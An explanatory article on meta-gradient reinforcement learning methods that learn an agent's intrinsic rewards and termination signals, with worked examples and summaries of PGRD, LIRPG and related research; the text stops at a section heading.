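# Meta-gradients for learning an agent's internal rewards and termination signals

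## Rewards, terminations and the two loops of learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. Usually a designer writes the reward by hand before training. A meta-gradient method does part of that job during training. The agent learns from signals it generates internally, and a second, slower process adjusts those signals so that learning from them leads to better results on the real task. These signals can include rewards and rules for when a stretch of behavior should stop.

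### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

An agent's policy is a function that takes a state and gives a probability for each action. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and the numbers inside the network are the policy parameters, θ. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. For a robot at a junction in a maze, the state is its position and the actions are "left" and "right". Before training, the policy might give each a probability of 0.5. One run through the maze, from the starting square to the exit, is an episode. Some tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, continue indefinitely and have no episodes.

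What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards that come after a given moment, with later ones shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. If it gets out on the third step, its return from the start is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it gets out on the thirtieth, the return is about 0.05. With γ at 1, both returns would be 1, so the robot would have no incentive to get out sooner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also gives a mathematical reason for discounting, which is that a discount below 1 keeps the return finite in a task that never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded.

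Let $J(\theta)$ be the return that the policy earns on average, counted from the start of an episode. The policy gradient is the derivative of $J$ with respect to θ, that is, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the average return fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over episodes under the current policy. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in θ that would make the action just taken more likely in that state, and the return $G_t$ scales that change. Most practical systems omit the factor $\gamma^t$. In practice, the agent runs an episode, computes the quantity in brackets, multiplies it by a small step size α and adds the result to θ.

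If the policy at the junction has a single parameter θ and turns right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then θ = 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The robot turns right and reaches the exit on its third step, for a return of 0.81. At θ = 0, the derivative of the log-probability of "right" is 0.5. With α = 0.1, and counting only this decision, θ moves to 0.1 × 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.0405. This raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to about 0.51, and training repeats such updates thousands of times.

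To use the formula, the agent differentiates only its own policy and samples the rest, so it needs no derivative of the maze. The reward enters the formula as a plain multiplier, so it is easy to calculate how a change in the reward changes the update.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Under this formula, every return is zero until the robot happens to find the exit, so every update is zero too. The robot learns nothing from a thousand failed episodes, even if some of them came close.

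Designers therefore often train on something other than the task score. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic reward. The extrinsic reward, such as the score in a video game, defines the task the designer wants done. The intrinsic reward comes from inside the agent and serves only to change the policy. An agent can train on the sum of the two or on the intrinsic reward alone, but the extrinsic return measures its success in either case.

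There are several reasons for the split. An exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, would give the lost robot something to learn from. Additions known as potential-based leave the ranking of behaviors unchanged but can make learning much faster or much slower. An agent with limited memory, computation or data may also do better on the task when it pursues a reward whose ideal policy differs from the task's own. The optimal reward problem starts from this observation.

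Hand-designed substitute rewards also go wrong. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game. This is the best argument for learning the intrinsic reward, since a process that keeps measuring the extrinsic return can detect that the captures aren't producing wins.

Learning an intrinsic reward doesn't help when the designer can't state the extrinsic reward, because the intrinsic reward still has to be tuned against some number. Zheng and colleagues give the examples of an agent that should satisfy the people it deals with and a system that has to trade energy use against throughput and latency.

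### Three meanings of termination

Termination can mean the end of an episode, as when the robot leaves the maze or a chess game reaches checkmate. No further reward follows, and the next episode starts afresh. The agent's actions may cause an episode to end, but the task sets the rule for when that happens, and the agent can't change it.

Termination can also mean the end of an option, a behavior lasting several steps, such as walking to a door. The episode continues, and the agent picks another option and keeps receiving rewards.

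The remaining meaning comes from reading the discount γ as the probability of continuing. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. The first reward always arrives. The second arrives only if the process continues after the first step, which has probability γ, and the third only if it continues twice, which has probability γ². The expected sum of rewards is then $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$, which is the discounted return.

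*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) derives this equivalence and puts the expected stopping time at $1/(1-\gamma)$. For γ = 0.9 that is ten steps. The imaginary process lasts exactly one step with probability 0.1, exactly two with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, exactly three with probability 0.081, and so on, and the average length is

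$$1 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.09 + 3 \times 0.081 + \cdots = 10$$

If every step gives a reward of 1, the discounted sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is also 10. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps. Individual runs vary widely around the average. At γ = 0.9, slightly more than half of the imaginary runs end by the seventh step, while about 35 percent go past the tenth. Papers also differ in how they number the steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from zero, so the mean at γ = 0.9 becomes nine, which counts only the steps after the first.

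How literally should one take this reading? *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a single γ implies the same chance of stopping everywhere, whatever the agent does, and that real endings often depend on the state or the action. A robot is more likely to run out of battery on a steep ramp than on the flat. The repair is to let the discount vary with the state:

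$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,R_{t+2} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,\gamma(S_{t+2})\,R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

When γ(s) is 0, later rewards don't count toward what the agent learns from earlier steps, even though the episode continues. A state-dependent discount can therefore act as a termination signal, and a learning process could adjust its values.

### Options and the manager

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options so that an agent could make decisions on a longer time scale than single actions. An option has three parts:

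- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination function β, which gives the probability β(s) that the option stops on arriving in state s;
- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start.

Their example is opening a door. The policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, the termination function detects that the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. The initiation set and termination function can also reduce the number of states the policy must handle. For a robot that docks with its battery charger, a designer could restrict the initiation set to states where the charger is in sight and set β to 1 everywhere else, so the docking policy only has to work when the charger is in sight.

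The policy that chooses among options is called a policy over options by Sutton and colleagues. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a more recent survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), calls it the high-level policy, and "manager" is a shorter name. In the simplest arrangement, the manager picks an option that is allowed to start in the current state. The option's policy then selects an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the option stops with the probability that β assigns to that state. The option's policy keeps selecting actions until the option stops, and then the manager chooses again. The end of an episode also ends whatever option is running, so β is 1 in every terminal state. An ordinary action can be treated as an option that always stops after one step.

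The arithmetic of discounts carries over. As Klissarov and colleagues note, an option with a constant stopping probability of 1/H lasts H steps on average, so β = 0.1 gives ten steps, just as γ = 0.9 does. The two symbols run in opposite directions, since β is a chance of stopping and γ a chance of continuing. (Some older papers define β the other way round.)

Discounting and termination can also act together. If an option earns 1 on every step, stops with probability 0.2 after each, and has its rewards discounted by 0.9 per step, it lasts five steps on average. Its second reward has a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, its third 0.72², and so on, so the expected discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. Learning a termination function therefore also changes the effective horizon of the option's own policy.

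An option's policy often learns from its own reward, which Klissarov and colleagues define as a signal internal to the option and distinct from the environment's reward. In the terms used above, it is an intrinsic reward. The docking option might receive a small reward for each step closer to the charger, while the extrinsic reward still depends only on whether the robot gets out of the maze.

Designers have mostly written these rewards and termination functions by hand, and a bad choice hurts the agent's performance. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a fixed set of options can rule out the best behavior, and that finding good options automatically can take more experience and computation than solving the task without options. The second warning applies to every method that learns options, including meta-gradients, so many researchers hope to make up for the extra experience and computation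 by reusing the same options across many tasks.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

An intrinsic reward function, a state-dependent discount, and an option's termination function all contain numbers that someone has to set. These numbers are called the meta-parameters, η. In a reward network, η is the network's weights.

Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, describe the training of such numbers as a two-level optimization. In the inner loop, η stays fixed while the agent makes M ordinary updates to its policy, using the signals that η produces:

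$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta_i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, M-1$$

Here $J_\eta$ is the average return computed with the learned signals. The outer loop then looks at the policy that came out, $\theta_M$, and asks how good it is at the real task:

$$\max_\eta \; J^{\text{ex}}\big(\theta_M(\eta)\big)$$

The superscript stands for "extrinsic". The notation $\theta_M(\eta)$ shows that the final policy depends on η, which shaped every update leading to it. The outer loop changes η a little, and the cycle repeats. A related line of theory is called bilevel reinforcement learning. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), for instance, also sets up an inner and an outer objective, with separate parameters for the reward and the policy. In the idealized form of such a problem, the inner loop runs until the policy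 is optimal for the current reward, whereas real agents stop after M updates, and M is often small.

The two loops must have different objectives. The outer loop maximizes only the extrinsic return, so a larger intrinsic reward helps only if the policy that learned from it does better at the task. If the outer loop maximized the intrinsic return, as the inner loop does, the reward network could succeed by giving a huge reward in every state, even if the robot never left the maze.

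### Differentiating through an update

To improve η the outer loop needs a derivative: if η changes slightly, how much does the extrinsic return change? The return does not depend on η directly. It depends on the updated policy, and the updated policy depends on η. The chain rule of calculus says that in such a case one multiplies the two sensitivities. With θ′ for the policy parameters after updating,

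$$\frac{dJ^{\text{ex}}}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ^{\text{ex}}}{d\theta'} \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

This product is the meta-gradient.

In the junction example, with θ = 0 and α = 0.1, the intrinsic reward could be a single number η that the robot receives for turning right. If the robot trains on that reward alone and turns right, the update gives θ′ = 0.1 × η × 0.5 = 0.05η, so raising η by one unit raises θ′ by 0.05. If the right turn always leads to the exit on the third step and the left turn to a dead end, the extrinsic return is 0.81 times the probability of turning right. Its derivative with respect to θ′ near θ′ = 0 is 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.2. The derivative of the extrinsic return with respect to η is therefore about 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is positive, so the outer loop should increase η. If the exit and the dead end were swapped, this derivative would be negative.

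A real agent has no formula for how the extrinsic return depends on θ′, because that would require a formula for the maze. It estimates the first factor from sampled episodes, using the policy gradient with extrinsic rewards. The agent therefore uses the policy gradient twice, once within the update and once to evaluate the result.

With millions of parameters, researchers use software to compute the second factor. The software records the computation as a long sequence of simple operations, each with a known derivative, then works backward through the record, multiplying the derivatives. This is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, and one backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every parameter. A policy update is also made of simple operations, so the same software can work backward through it too. For M updates, it treats the whole sequence as one long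 computation, which researchers call unrolling, and adds up the influence that η had at each update. According to Xu and colleagues, the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. It also needs memory to store the intermediate values of every update it goes through.

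## The optimal reward problem and gradients through a planner (2009–2016)

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward a designer should build into a learning agent when the designer cares only about the agent's score on some other measure. They based the problem on evolution, where natural selection favors animals that leave offspring, but the animals learn from more immediate signals, such as food and thirst.

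Their answer is a definition. Fix an agent $A$, including its learning algorithm and its memory. Fix a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, a distribution $P$ over environments, and a fitness function $F$ that scores the agent's whole lifetime $h$. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, e\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

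Here $\langle A(r), e\rangle$ stands for agent $A$ acting in environment $e$ and learning from reward $r$. Fitness is the extrinsic return, $r$ is the intrinsic reward, and the search over $r$ is an outer loop around the agent's learning. If the candidate rewards include the extrinsic reward, the optimal reward can't do worse than it on average.

The definition depends on the agent. Two agents with different memories or learning rates may need different rewards for the same task.

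### Searching thousands of rewards

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and thirst came back with probability 0.1 per step. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value.

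The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst also penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

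The second experiment put food inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a slightly higher reward for opening boxes than for doing nothing (−0.01 against −0.05 for a hungry agent). Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and when food appeared they began collecting it at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best purely food-based reward function had to start learning about boxes then.

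*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, extended the work in 2010 and distinguished the role of the reward from that of learning. The reward captures what stays the same across environments, such as food being in boxes, while learning within a lifetime captures what varies, such as which corners the boxes are in.

Both papers found their rewards by trying every candidate on a grid. For the boxes with delayed food, testing 54,000 candidates in 200 sampled environments for 20,000 steps per life comes to 216 billion simulated steps, not counting the different learning and exploration rates tried with each candidate. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. With ten values for each parameter, seven parameters give ten million candidates and twenty give 10²⁰, while a small neural network has thousands of weights.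 Singh and colleagues called finding the true optimum "usually intractable" and settled for a good reward.

Smarter searches included the one in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), which evolved reward functions in the form of small programs. But a search of this kind still yields only a score for each candidate, which doesn't show which parameter to change or in which direction.

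### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

If an agent could always find the policy with the highest expected return for its reward, giving it the extrinsic reward would maximize its expected extrinsic return. So a different reward can help only if the agent falls short of this ideal, which includes exploring well from the first step. Q-learning would eventually find the best policy for the boxes, but the agents' lives were too short for that, and fitness is measured over the whole life.

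Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying the limitation. Their agent was a bird in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The bird learned a model of where each action leads and used it to plan $d$ steps ahead. With the extrinsic reward alone, a bird more than $d$ steps from the worm assigned every action the same value and moved at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in its current location, and searched for the best bonus weight separately for each depth.

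The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan and so can't use any reward, or at depth 8, which is enough to reach the worm from anywhere. At depths in between it helped a great deal, and in some cases a bird with the bonus did as well as one that planned two steps deeper without it.

The bonus mattered even more when the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when they were on the same square. Its model treated its current observation as the full state, so it kept predicting food where it had found food before. Over 10,000 steps in Singh and colleagues' 2010 experiments, this bird ate about one worm with the extrinsic reward and about 409 with the best intrinsic reward, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best intrinsic reward weighted the recency bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147.

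An intrinsic reward doesn't remove the limitation, though. In longer runs, Sorg and colleagues compared the bird with the best intrinsic reward to one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked. The first ate 0.075 worms per step, and the second ate 0.115.

The argument is about the best agent one could build within given limits, but finding that agent is intractable, so Sorg and colleagues used agents with conventional settings. This weakens the comparison, because tuning something other than the reward might have produced some of the same gain. They partly addressed this with Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. They varied how finely the agent divided the state space, and from many starting points a better reward helped more than a better resolution.

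### Potential-based shaping

Designers had been adding extra rewards for years, usually on the condition that the additions shouldn't change what the agent ultimately learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that meet this condition. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, and adds the following reward to each move from state $s$ to state $s'$:

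$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

(This $F$ has nothing to do with fitness.) Over $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right vanishes, and the agent's return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever it does. The best policy therefore stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

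Shaping does change the speed of learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with shaping behaves exactly like one without shaping that starts with Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values for each state s. Learning gradually overwrites those initial values.

This is why shaping can't help the bird that couldn't see the worm. The bird had already found the best policy under its faulty model, and that policy left it stuck. Shaping would have preserved that policy. The recency bonus worked because it permanently changed the bird's behavior.

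When a planner has a short horizon of $d$ steps, the term $\gamma^d\,\Phi(s_d)$ doesn't vanish, so shaping amounts to adding an estimate of how good the last state in each plan is. Chess programs routinely use such estimates. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, showed that a freely chosen reward can do everything these estimates can, and found that it did better in several domains, including the board game Othello.

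### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search with an algorithm called Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD). PGRD treats the numbers in the reward as the parameters of a policy and adjusts them with an ordinary policy gradient. This is possible because the planner turns a reward into behavior by a fixed calculation.

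The reward $R(o, a; \eta)$ is a weighted sum of features of the observation $o$ and the action $a$, and the weights are the meta-parameters η. At every step the agent plans with its model $T$, where $T(o' \mid o, a)$ is the probability of observing $o'$ next. It works outward from $Q^0 = R$:

$$Q^d(o, a; \eta) = R(o, a; \eta) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o, a)\, \max_b Q^{d-1}(o', b; \eta)$$

An agent that always took the action with the highest score would be useless for this purpose. A tiny change in η would usually leave the choice as it was, and occasionally flip it, so the derivative would be zero or undefined. PGRD instead picks actions at random with probabilities that rise smoothly with their scores:

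$$\mu(a \mid o; \eta) = \frac{e^{\tau Q^d(o, a; \eta)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q^d(o, b; \eta)}}$$

The larger τ is, the more often the agent takes the top-scoring action. The derivative of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_\eta \log \mu(a \mid o; \eta) = \tau\Big[\nabla_\eta Q^d(o, a; \eta) - \sum_b \mu(b \mid o; \eta)\,\nabla_\eta Q^d(o, b; \eta)\Big]$$

That leaves the derivative of the planner's scores. The maximum in the planning formula looks like an obstacle, but a small change in η almost never changes which action is best, so one can differentiate along the best action $b^*$ and ignore the others:

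$$\nabla_\eta Q^d(o, a; \eta) = \nabla_\eta R(o, a; \eta) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o, a)\, \nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}(o', b^*; \eta)$$

This has the same shape as the planning formula, so the agent can compute both in the same pass.

Finally, the agent acts, receives the extrinsic reward $r^{\text{ex}}$, and updates η. Since a reward may be due to earlier actions, it keeps a fading record $z$ of the recent derivatives:

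$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla_\eta \log \mu(a \mid o; \eta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha\, r^{\text{ex}} z$$

(β here sets how slowly the record fades and isn't a termination function.)

In the maze example, η can be an intrinsic reward for standing on the square to the right of the junction. With one step of lookahead and γ = 0.9, the planner gives "right" a score of 0.9η and "left" a score of 0. At η = 0 and τ = 1, both have probability 0.5. If the robot goes right, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to η is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The extrinsic reward of 1 arrives on the third step, when the record of this decision has decayed to 0.81 of its original size with β = 0.9. With α = 0.1, and counting only this decision, η rises by 0.1 × 0.81 × 0.45, or about 0.036, and the probability of turning right rises to about 0.508.

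Sorg and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions that include a fixed model, η settles at a stable point, typically a local optimum of the extrinsic return. They also proved that if the reward has a separate entry for every observation and action, some setting of it makes up for any error in the model.

They tested PGRD on the bird, starting from the extrinsic reward. When the bird had full vision and learned its model as it went, adapting the reward improved the results at every planning depth below six, which was deep enough to reach any worm in this version. When the reward had a separate entry for every observation and action, birds at all depths came close to the best possible score. With a few recency features instead, birds reached that level faster at depths three to five but fell short at lower depths. When the birds had a wrong model, one without walls between the corridors,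 learning took more than ten times as long. Planning then slowed learning further, and birds that didn't plan learned fastest, but birds at every depth eventually reached the best score, as the theory predicts.

### A learned bonus for Atari games

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) extended PGRD from these tiny environments to 25 Atari games, using a neural network to compute a reward bonus from the last four screen images. The planner was UCT, a tree search that simulates many continuations of the game and scores each action by the average discounted reward that followed it. It used the game emulator as its model. During planning, the reward was the change in game score plus the bonus, but the network was trained using only the real game score.

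The derivative is simple because an action's score is an average over simulations. If the search tried an action $n$ times, a reward received $h$ steps into one of those simulations has weight $\gamma^h/n$ in the action's score, and backpropagation then gives the derivative with respect to the network's weights. The calculation treats the simulations as fixed, although changing the bonus would also change which moves the search tries. The original PGRD was too noisy for a network of this size and could make its weights diverge, so Guo and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a running average from each reward.

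After at most 5,000 games of training, the bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of the 25 games. It multiplied the score by more than ten in four of them, including StarGunner, where the average rose from 21,050 to 826,785. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, the network learned to penalize moves that lead off the edge. The player loses a life many steps after such a move, so a search with few simulations often fails to link the loss to the move.

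Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues also gave plain UCT more time, either to search twice as deep or to run twice as many simulations. UCT with the bonus beat the better of these two versions in 15 of the 18 games. In Asterix it scored only 60,353 points, against 99,728 for the deeper search. The comparison is fair on time per decision, but it doesn't count the thousands of games used to train the bonus. The results are still good evidence that a gradient can train a reward with far more parameters than any exhaustive search could handle.

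### Agents that learn without a model

PGRD works because the planner starts afresh at every step. Given the model, the current η determines the current policy, so the derivative passes through only one round of planning. Most reinforcement learning agents don't plan, and many have no model or simulator to plan with. The θ of such an agent depends on every reward it has trained on, so changing η doesn't affect its behavior until it has learned from the new reward. Finding the gradient then requires differentiating through the learning process, which Zheng and colleagues did in 2018 for a single policy update.

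## Learning a reward by differentiating through one policy update (2018)

Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), trains two neural networks together. One is the policy, with parameters θ. The other, with meta-parameters η, takes a state and an action and outputs an intrinsic reward, $r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s, a)$.

### The derivation

Each round begins with an episode under the current policy. Let $r^{\text{ex}}_i$ be the extrinsic reward for step $i$. The agent adds the intrinsic reward to it with a fixed weight λ, and computes the return from every step $t$:

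$$G^{\text{ex+in}}_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\big(r^{\text{ex}}_i + \lambda\, r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_i, a_i)\big)$$

The policy then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on this mixed return:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t G^{\text{ex+in}}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The next quantity is the derivative of θ′ with respect to η. The episode is already over, so its states, actions and extrinsic rewards are fixed numbers, and LIRPG treats the old θ as a fixed number too. Only the intrinsic rewards still depend on η:

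$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \alpha\lambda \sum_t \Big(\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_i, a_i)\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This needs only first derivatives, one from each network. A Hessian would appear if the calculation went back through a second update.

The other factor is the gradient of the extrinsic return at the new parameters. With a fresh episode under the updated policy, the agent could estimate it by the usual formula, leaving the intrinsic reward out:

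$$g = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \approx \sum_t G^{\text{ex}}_t\, \nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The product of the two factors is the meta-gradient, and the outer loop adds it to η with a step size β. Sorting the terms by the step at which each intrinsic reward arrived shows what the product does:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} = \alpha\lambda \sum_i \Big[\sum_{t \le i} \gamma^{i-t}\; g \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\, \nabla_\eta r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s_i, a_i)$$

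The bracket is a single number for each step. A reward at step $i$ makes all the actions up to step $i$ more likely, and the dot product with $g$ estimates whether that would raise the extrinsic return. The outer loop raises the intrinsic reward for that state and action if the bracket is positive and lowers it if the bracket is negative.

### Reusing the episode

A fresh episode for every evaluation would double the experience the agent needs. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the first episode, with a correction called importance sampling. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would take it with probability 0.6, that action counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, the weighted estimate simplifies to

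$$\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \approx \sum_t G^{\text{ex}}_t\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The correction is partial because it reweights each action separately. The states and returns in the formula still come from the old policy, although the new policy would reach different states and act differently afterwards. The two policies are close after one small update, so the error should be small.

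A reviewer of Zheng and colleagues' conference submission asked whether the division could make the gradient too large. This could happen if the update sharply raised the probability of an action the old policy rarely took. In their implementation, Zheng and colleagues cap the length of the gradient at 0.5, which limits the damage from any one update.

### A two-armed bandit

A bandit is a task with one state and one action per episode, where the available actions are called arms. Suppose arm a gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and arm b gives 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses a with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at θ = 0, so both arms have probability 0.5. The intrinsic reward is η for a and 0 for b. All step sizes and λ are 1, and η starts at 0.

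On average the agent receives $(1+\eta)\,\sigma(\theta)$ from the two rewards together. The derivative of σ(θ) is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, so the expected update gives

$$\theta' = 0.25\,(1+\eta)$$

With η = 0 this is θ′ = 0.25, and dθ′/dη = 0.25. The updated policy chooses a with probability σ(0.25) ≈ 0.562, which is also its extrinsic return. The derivative of that return with respect to θ′ is 0.562 × 0.438 ≈ 0.246. The meta-gradient is therefore

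$$0.246 \times 0.25 \approx 0.0615$$

A small increase in η therefore raises the extrinsic return after the next policy update by about 0.0615 times that increase. This approximation is still good for an increase of a full unit. With η = 1, the update gives θ′ = 0.5 and a return of 0.622, which is 0.060 higher than with η = 0. The outer loop moves η only from 0 to 0.0615.

In this example, the extrinsic reward already favors arm a, and the intrinsic reward acts as a larger step size. With η = 1, the policy moves twice as far in the right direction, which increases the return that the outer loop measures after one update. The meta-gradient is positive for every value of η, so η would grow forever. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by ending the reward network with a function that keeps its output between −1 and 1.

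A real agent would pull an arm instead of computing an average. If it pulls a, then θ′ = 0.5 and dθ′/dη = 0.5. If it pulls b, the update is zero and η has no effect on it. With fresh pulls for the evaluation, the average meta-gradient is 0.0588 instead of 0.0615. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of difference compositional bias. It arises because the gradient at an average policy differs from the average of the gradients at many noisy policies. Their bound on the bias shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes per update.

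Reusing the same pull adds a larger error. The agent's estimate is 0.235 after pulling a and 0 after pulling b, which averages to 0.1175, twice the value with fresh pulls. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because η affects the update only when the agent pulls a, and the reused pull then always contributes an extrinsic reward of 1. Averaging over more pulls removes most of the error. With 80 pulls per update, the estimate would be about 1 percent above 0.0615.

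Liu and colleagues also tested LIRPG in small random environments where they could calculate the exact meta-gradient. For one policy update, the estimates came closer to the exact value with more samples, and two ways of computing the derivatives did about equally well. Their performance differed only when the calculation covered several updates.

### Fifteen Atari games

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient agent with an extra network that predicts returns. Subtracting the prediction from each actual return makes the updates less noisy. They chose 15 Atari games in which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement, which excluded games where A2C rarely scores. They ran each agent five times on each game, for 50 million steps per run. Each update used 80 steps, five from each of 16 parallel copies of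 the game.

There were three baselines. The first was A2C trained on the game score alone. The second added a constant bonus for every step the agent survived, which is a sensible rule of thumb in games where staying alive leads to more points. The third added an exploration bonus from a method called pixel-SimHash, which groups similar screens and gives a larger bonus for groups the agent has seldom seen. The differences in score, normalized by human scores, were as follows:

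| Baseline | Games in which LIRPG scored higher | Median difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C alone | 15 of 15 | +14% | +2% to +189% |
| A2C with survival bonus | 13 of 15 | +6% | −11% to +179% |
| A2C with exploration bonus | 14 of 15, one tie | +7% | 0% to +62% |

LIRPG's largest gain over every baseline came in UpNDown, a driving game. Its median advantage over the survival bonus was less than half its median advantage over plain A2C, so a single constant bonus can achieve much of the benefit in many of these games. In Asterix, LIRPG outscored plain A2C by 44 percent but lost to the survival bonus by 7 percent. It also lost to the bonus in SpaceInvaders, by 11 percent.

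The comparison favors LIRPG because Zheng and colleagues tuned it separately for each game. They tried 24 combinations, pairing six values of λ with four values of another weight, and plotted the best. Plain A2C kept its default settings, and the survival bonus had one value for all games, chosen from four candidates on two of them. Even if LIRPG had no effect and the 24 results differed only by chance, the best would still come out nearly two standard errors above the true average. That could explain some of the gains of 2 to 5 percent in five of the games, but hardly the gain in UpNDown.

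To test whether the reward network had learned more than a constant preference for certain actions, Zheng and colleagues froze both networks after a good run in each game and recorded another 100,000 steps. For most actions the intrinsic reward varied widely during play, so it depended on the state as well as the action.

### Simulated robots with delayed rewards

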